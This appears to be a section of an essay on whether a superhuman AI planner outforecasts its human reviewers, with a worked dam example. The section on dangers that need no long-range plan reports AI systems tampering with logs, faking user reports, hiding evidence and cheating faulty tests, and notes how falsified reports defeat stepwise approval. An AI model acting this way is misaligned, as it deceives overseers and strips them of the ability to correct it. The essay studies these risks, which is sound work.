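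Sunstein compares this to an older debate about whether a government could plan a whole economy. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that it could not, because no central planner could collect what millions of people know about their own circumstances. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, Sunstein also relies on Hayek's later claim that nobody can predict, or even fully explain, events in a sufficiently complex system. One of Sunstein's examples is the Fragile Families Challenge. He concedes that a powerful AI with enough data might give accurate probability ranges, which may narrow as AI improves, but he expects some to stay wide.

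If the limit comes from missing data, the planner and its reviewers share it only while both lack the data. For example, a machine that films a coin flip with a high-speed camera could in principle work out how the coin will land, while a person watching still has to guess, though Sunstein doubts that AI will soon predict a coin flip.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect AI to weaken Hayek's objection to central control. A shopkeeper once knew what local customers liked far better than a distant executive did. Now the executive can learn much of this from sales data, and AI can process more data than any human manager. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger companies, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with these predictions.

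The two positions are partly compatible, because they concern different kinds of knowledge. AI can gather what the shopkeeper already knows, but in 2005 nobody knew whether Taylor Swift would become a star, so there was no such knowledge to gather. A planner's informational advantage is therefore likely to be greatest for present conditions and the consequences that follow closely from them.

Disclosure can reduce that advantage. Once knowledge is in a database, the planner can easily copy it to the reviewer. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe patterns that AI finds and no person could feasibly list, such as those it uses to predict protein shapes. A reviewer given the raw data may be unable to use these patterns. In the formula, disclosure makes the two values of F equal, but the reviewer's approximation error remains.

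### Forecasts that chaos leaves possible

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, objected that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. A typical bounded chaotic system eventually loses information about its starting state, and only a fixed long-run distribution remains. But wealth and technology have grown for centuries and are not yet near any physical limit. Kosoy concluded that a more intelligent planner could still have a large advantage in long-term planning.

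Suppose two companies start with equal sales, which grow by 5% a year at the first and 7% at the second. Sales in any single year can be 20% above or below the trend, and nobody can predict which years will be bad. But after 20 years, the second company's trend is 46% higher than the first's. A planner who can tell which investments lead to faster growth therefore has valuable long-range foresight, even without forecasting any particular year.

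Barak answered that one can separate the predictable trend from the chaotic part. A fairly simple baseline describes the trend best, so people can use it too, while the chaotic part is noise over the long run. Complicated rules also tend to be more sensitive to noise. Suppose someone reads 101 switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and has a 10% chance of misreading each one. They will still judge correctly whether most switches are on about four times in five, but they will do practically no better than guessing at whether the number of switches that are on is odd.

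Kosoy thought this claim needed to be stated more rigorously before it could support the argument. Slow and fast processes run at the same time, so a planner can start from the slow ones and work back to the actions needed now. A plan can also be simple and robust yet very hard to find. Barak's point counts against intricate strategies, but not against a simple investment that only the planner has recognised as good.

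A reviewer can also have the wrong base rate. Suppose a toll would reduce the share of mornings on which the tunnel jams from 50% to 30%, and only the planner realises this. If the reviewer still forecasts 50%, the planner's forecasts will score better by an average of 0.08 nats per morning, however far ahead they are made. The bound doesn't apply, because 50% is no longer the true base rate. Many plans are meant to change a base rate, which weakens the premise that a competent reviewer can look up the correct one.

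### Planning around the unpredictable

A planner can also avoid systems it cannot forecast, as professional pinball players do, or hold some of them steady with frequent corrections. Sometimes it can steady a system without feedback. For example, a pendulum will stay upside down if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough.

A planner may be able to make people's behaviour more predictable, for example by signing long contracts or buying up competitors who might respond. Both the planner and the reviewer can then forecast the plan's consequences more easily. But the consequences may be predictable because other people have lost the power to respond, so a reviewer shouldn't treat predictability as a sign of safety.

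A planner can also use short-range skill repeatedly. A trader who forecasts tomorrow's prices slightly better than everyone else may be rich in ten years without ever making a ten-year forecast. A planner who foresees only the nearer consequences better than others could therefore still get vastly better results.

Critics also object that the same argument would imply that people have little advantage over chimpanzees. The two-week limit on weather forecasts applies to both, but people have far more control over the world. Engineers have sent astronauts to the Moon despite the chaos in the atmosphere. Anyone claiming that a superintelligence would gain little has to show that people have already found most of the predictable structure in the world, and nobody has a good measure of how much is left. On ForecastBench, the best AI systems have matched the best human forecasters, but mostly on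 short-range questions.

Barak and Edelman answer the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that people will have AI engineers working for them, while chimpanzees have no human engineers. They add that people owe much of their power to language, printing and the internet, which let them combine their abilities, and that AI tools will add to this. Kosoy doubts that AI tools would close the gap, because people would first have to specify what they want. Even for a short-term task such as preventing a cyberattack, it is hard to write an exact definition of "attack" that covers every way into a computer system.

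### Dangers that need no long-range plan

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Barak and Edelman that a system could be dangerous even if it were no better than people at long-range planning. If a company trains an AI system to write software and rewards it when the results look good, training may favour a system that uses its skill at short tasks to alter logs, fake user reports and hide evidence of trouble. The AI agents that cheated to pass a faulty test in Vaid's experiments also needed no long-range plan.

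If the company discovers the tampering months later and trains the system not to repeat it, the system may become honest, or it may learn to hide its tampering for longer. In 2022 Christiano guessed there was roughly a 40% chance of this becoming a significant problem if developers kept using similar methods.

Edelman answered that companies would have to ignore the danger Christiano described. A dishonest AI system would hurt the company that used it, as a dishonest accountant does, and companies already pay for precautions against such accountants. Other critics replied that much of the harm could fall on outsiders, as with carbon emissions, and that a company might be satisfied once the visible problems disappeared.

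This objection matters especially for stepwise approval, which replaces a long forecast with regular reports on results. If the planner can falsify the reports, the reviewer may approve one bad step after another, even though nobody had to forecast more than a few weeks ahead, so the measurements have to come from people or instruments that the planner doesn't control.

### Foresight and understanding

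The shared-limits argument is about how far ahead a planner and its reviewers can forecast. Limits on long-range forecasting don't narrow the gap between them in understanding consequences that are already predictable. For example, a program's code may contain everything needed to predict that it will fail tomorrow, but a human reviewer might miss the fault that a superhuman planner sees at once.

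Barak and Edelman suggest that a powerful system could narrow this second gap by explaining its reasoning to a simpler checker, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. But an explanation can show why a plan should bring a benefit and still leave out a side effect that only the planner has noticed. Reviewers also make mistakes. According to the publisher's summary of Sunstein's *Imperfect Oracle* (2025), human judgements go wrong in systematic ways, and AI judges better in some important respects.

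Beyond the horizon, planner and reviewer are closer to equals, but neither can certify that a plan is safe. If similar plans have run many times and few ended in disaster, that record is some reassurance, but an unprecedented plan doesn't have one. Heninger and Johnson add that the statistics of some chaotic systems can themselves change unpredictably. Others can settle into very different patterns depending on how they start, as in the earlier example of a bank that could end with 5% or 95% of its depositors withdrawing.

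### One plan, six consequences

In an invented example, a superhuman AI system proposes new software for the dam above a town. The software would release water before forecast storms to make room in the reservoir. Because this would make floods rarer, the plan also opens the flood plain to new houses.

| Consequence | Lead time | What the planner can know | What the reviewer can know | What review can rest on |
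|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir level after a release | Hours | Almost the exact level | Almost the exact level | Checking the arithmetic |
| A software fault that opens the gates at the wrong time | Seconds after a rare set of sensor readings | Possibly the exact readings | Perhaps nothing | Proofs, tests and an independent AI system |
| Whether it rains on a given day next spring | Months | The base rate | The base rate | Weather records |
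| How many houses people build on the flood plain | 1–10 years | A range, perhaps a narrow one | A wider range | Other towns' experience and a cap on permits |
| How often the river floods | 20 years | A good estimate | A rougher estimate | Flood records and independent models |
| What the town will need the land for | 60 years | Very little | Very little | Keeping the choice open |

The planner can't forecast next spring's rain any better than the reviewer can, but the reviewer doesn't need that forecast because the plan doesn't depend on which days are wet. The planner's largest advantage may be in assessing the software fault, which could cause a flood within hours.

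Whether the plan does any good could depend on the number of new houses. Suppose a flood now hits 1,000 houses once in 50 years on average, or 20 houses a year. The new releases would halve the frequency of floods, which reduces the average to 10 houses a year. But if people build 2,000 more houses on the flood plain, each flood will hit 3,000, and the average will rise to 30. With a cap of 500 new houses, the average would be 15, still below today's 20. The reviewer can do these calculations without knowing when any flood will come.

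It would take a long time to tell from results whether the plan had worked. The town has an 82% chance of going 20 years without a flood with the plan and a 67% chance without it, so 20 years without a flood would be only weak evidence for the plan. A superhuman planner would have to wait for the flood record just as its reviewers would.

Once independent tests of the software are complete, the reviewer could approve the releases, which the town can stop at any time. Houses may stand for a century, so the reviewer has good reason to hold back most of the permits. If the planner argues that the land will never be needed for anything else, its excellent record of predicting water levels a week ahead is no reason to believe it.
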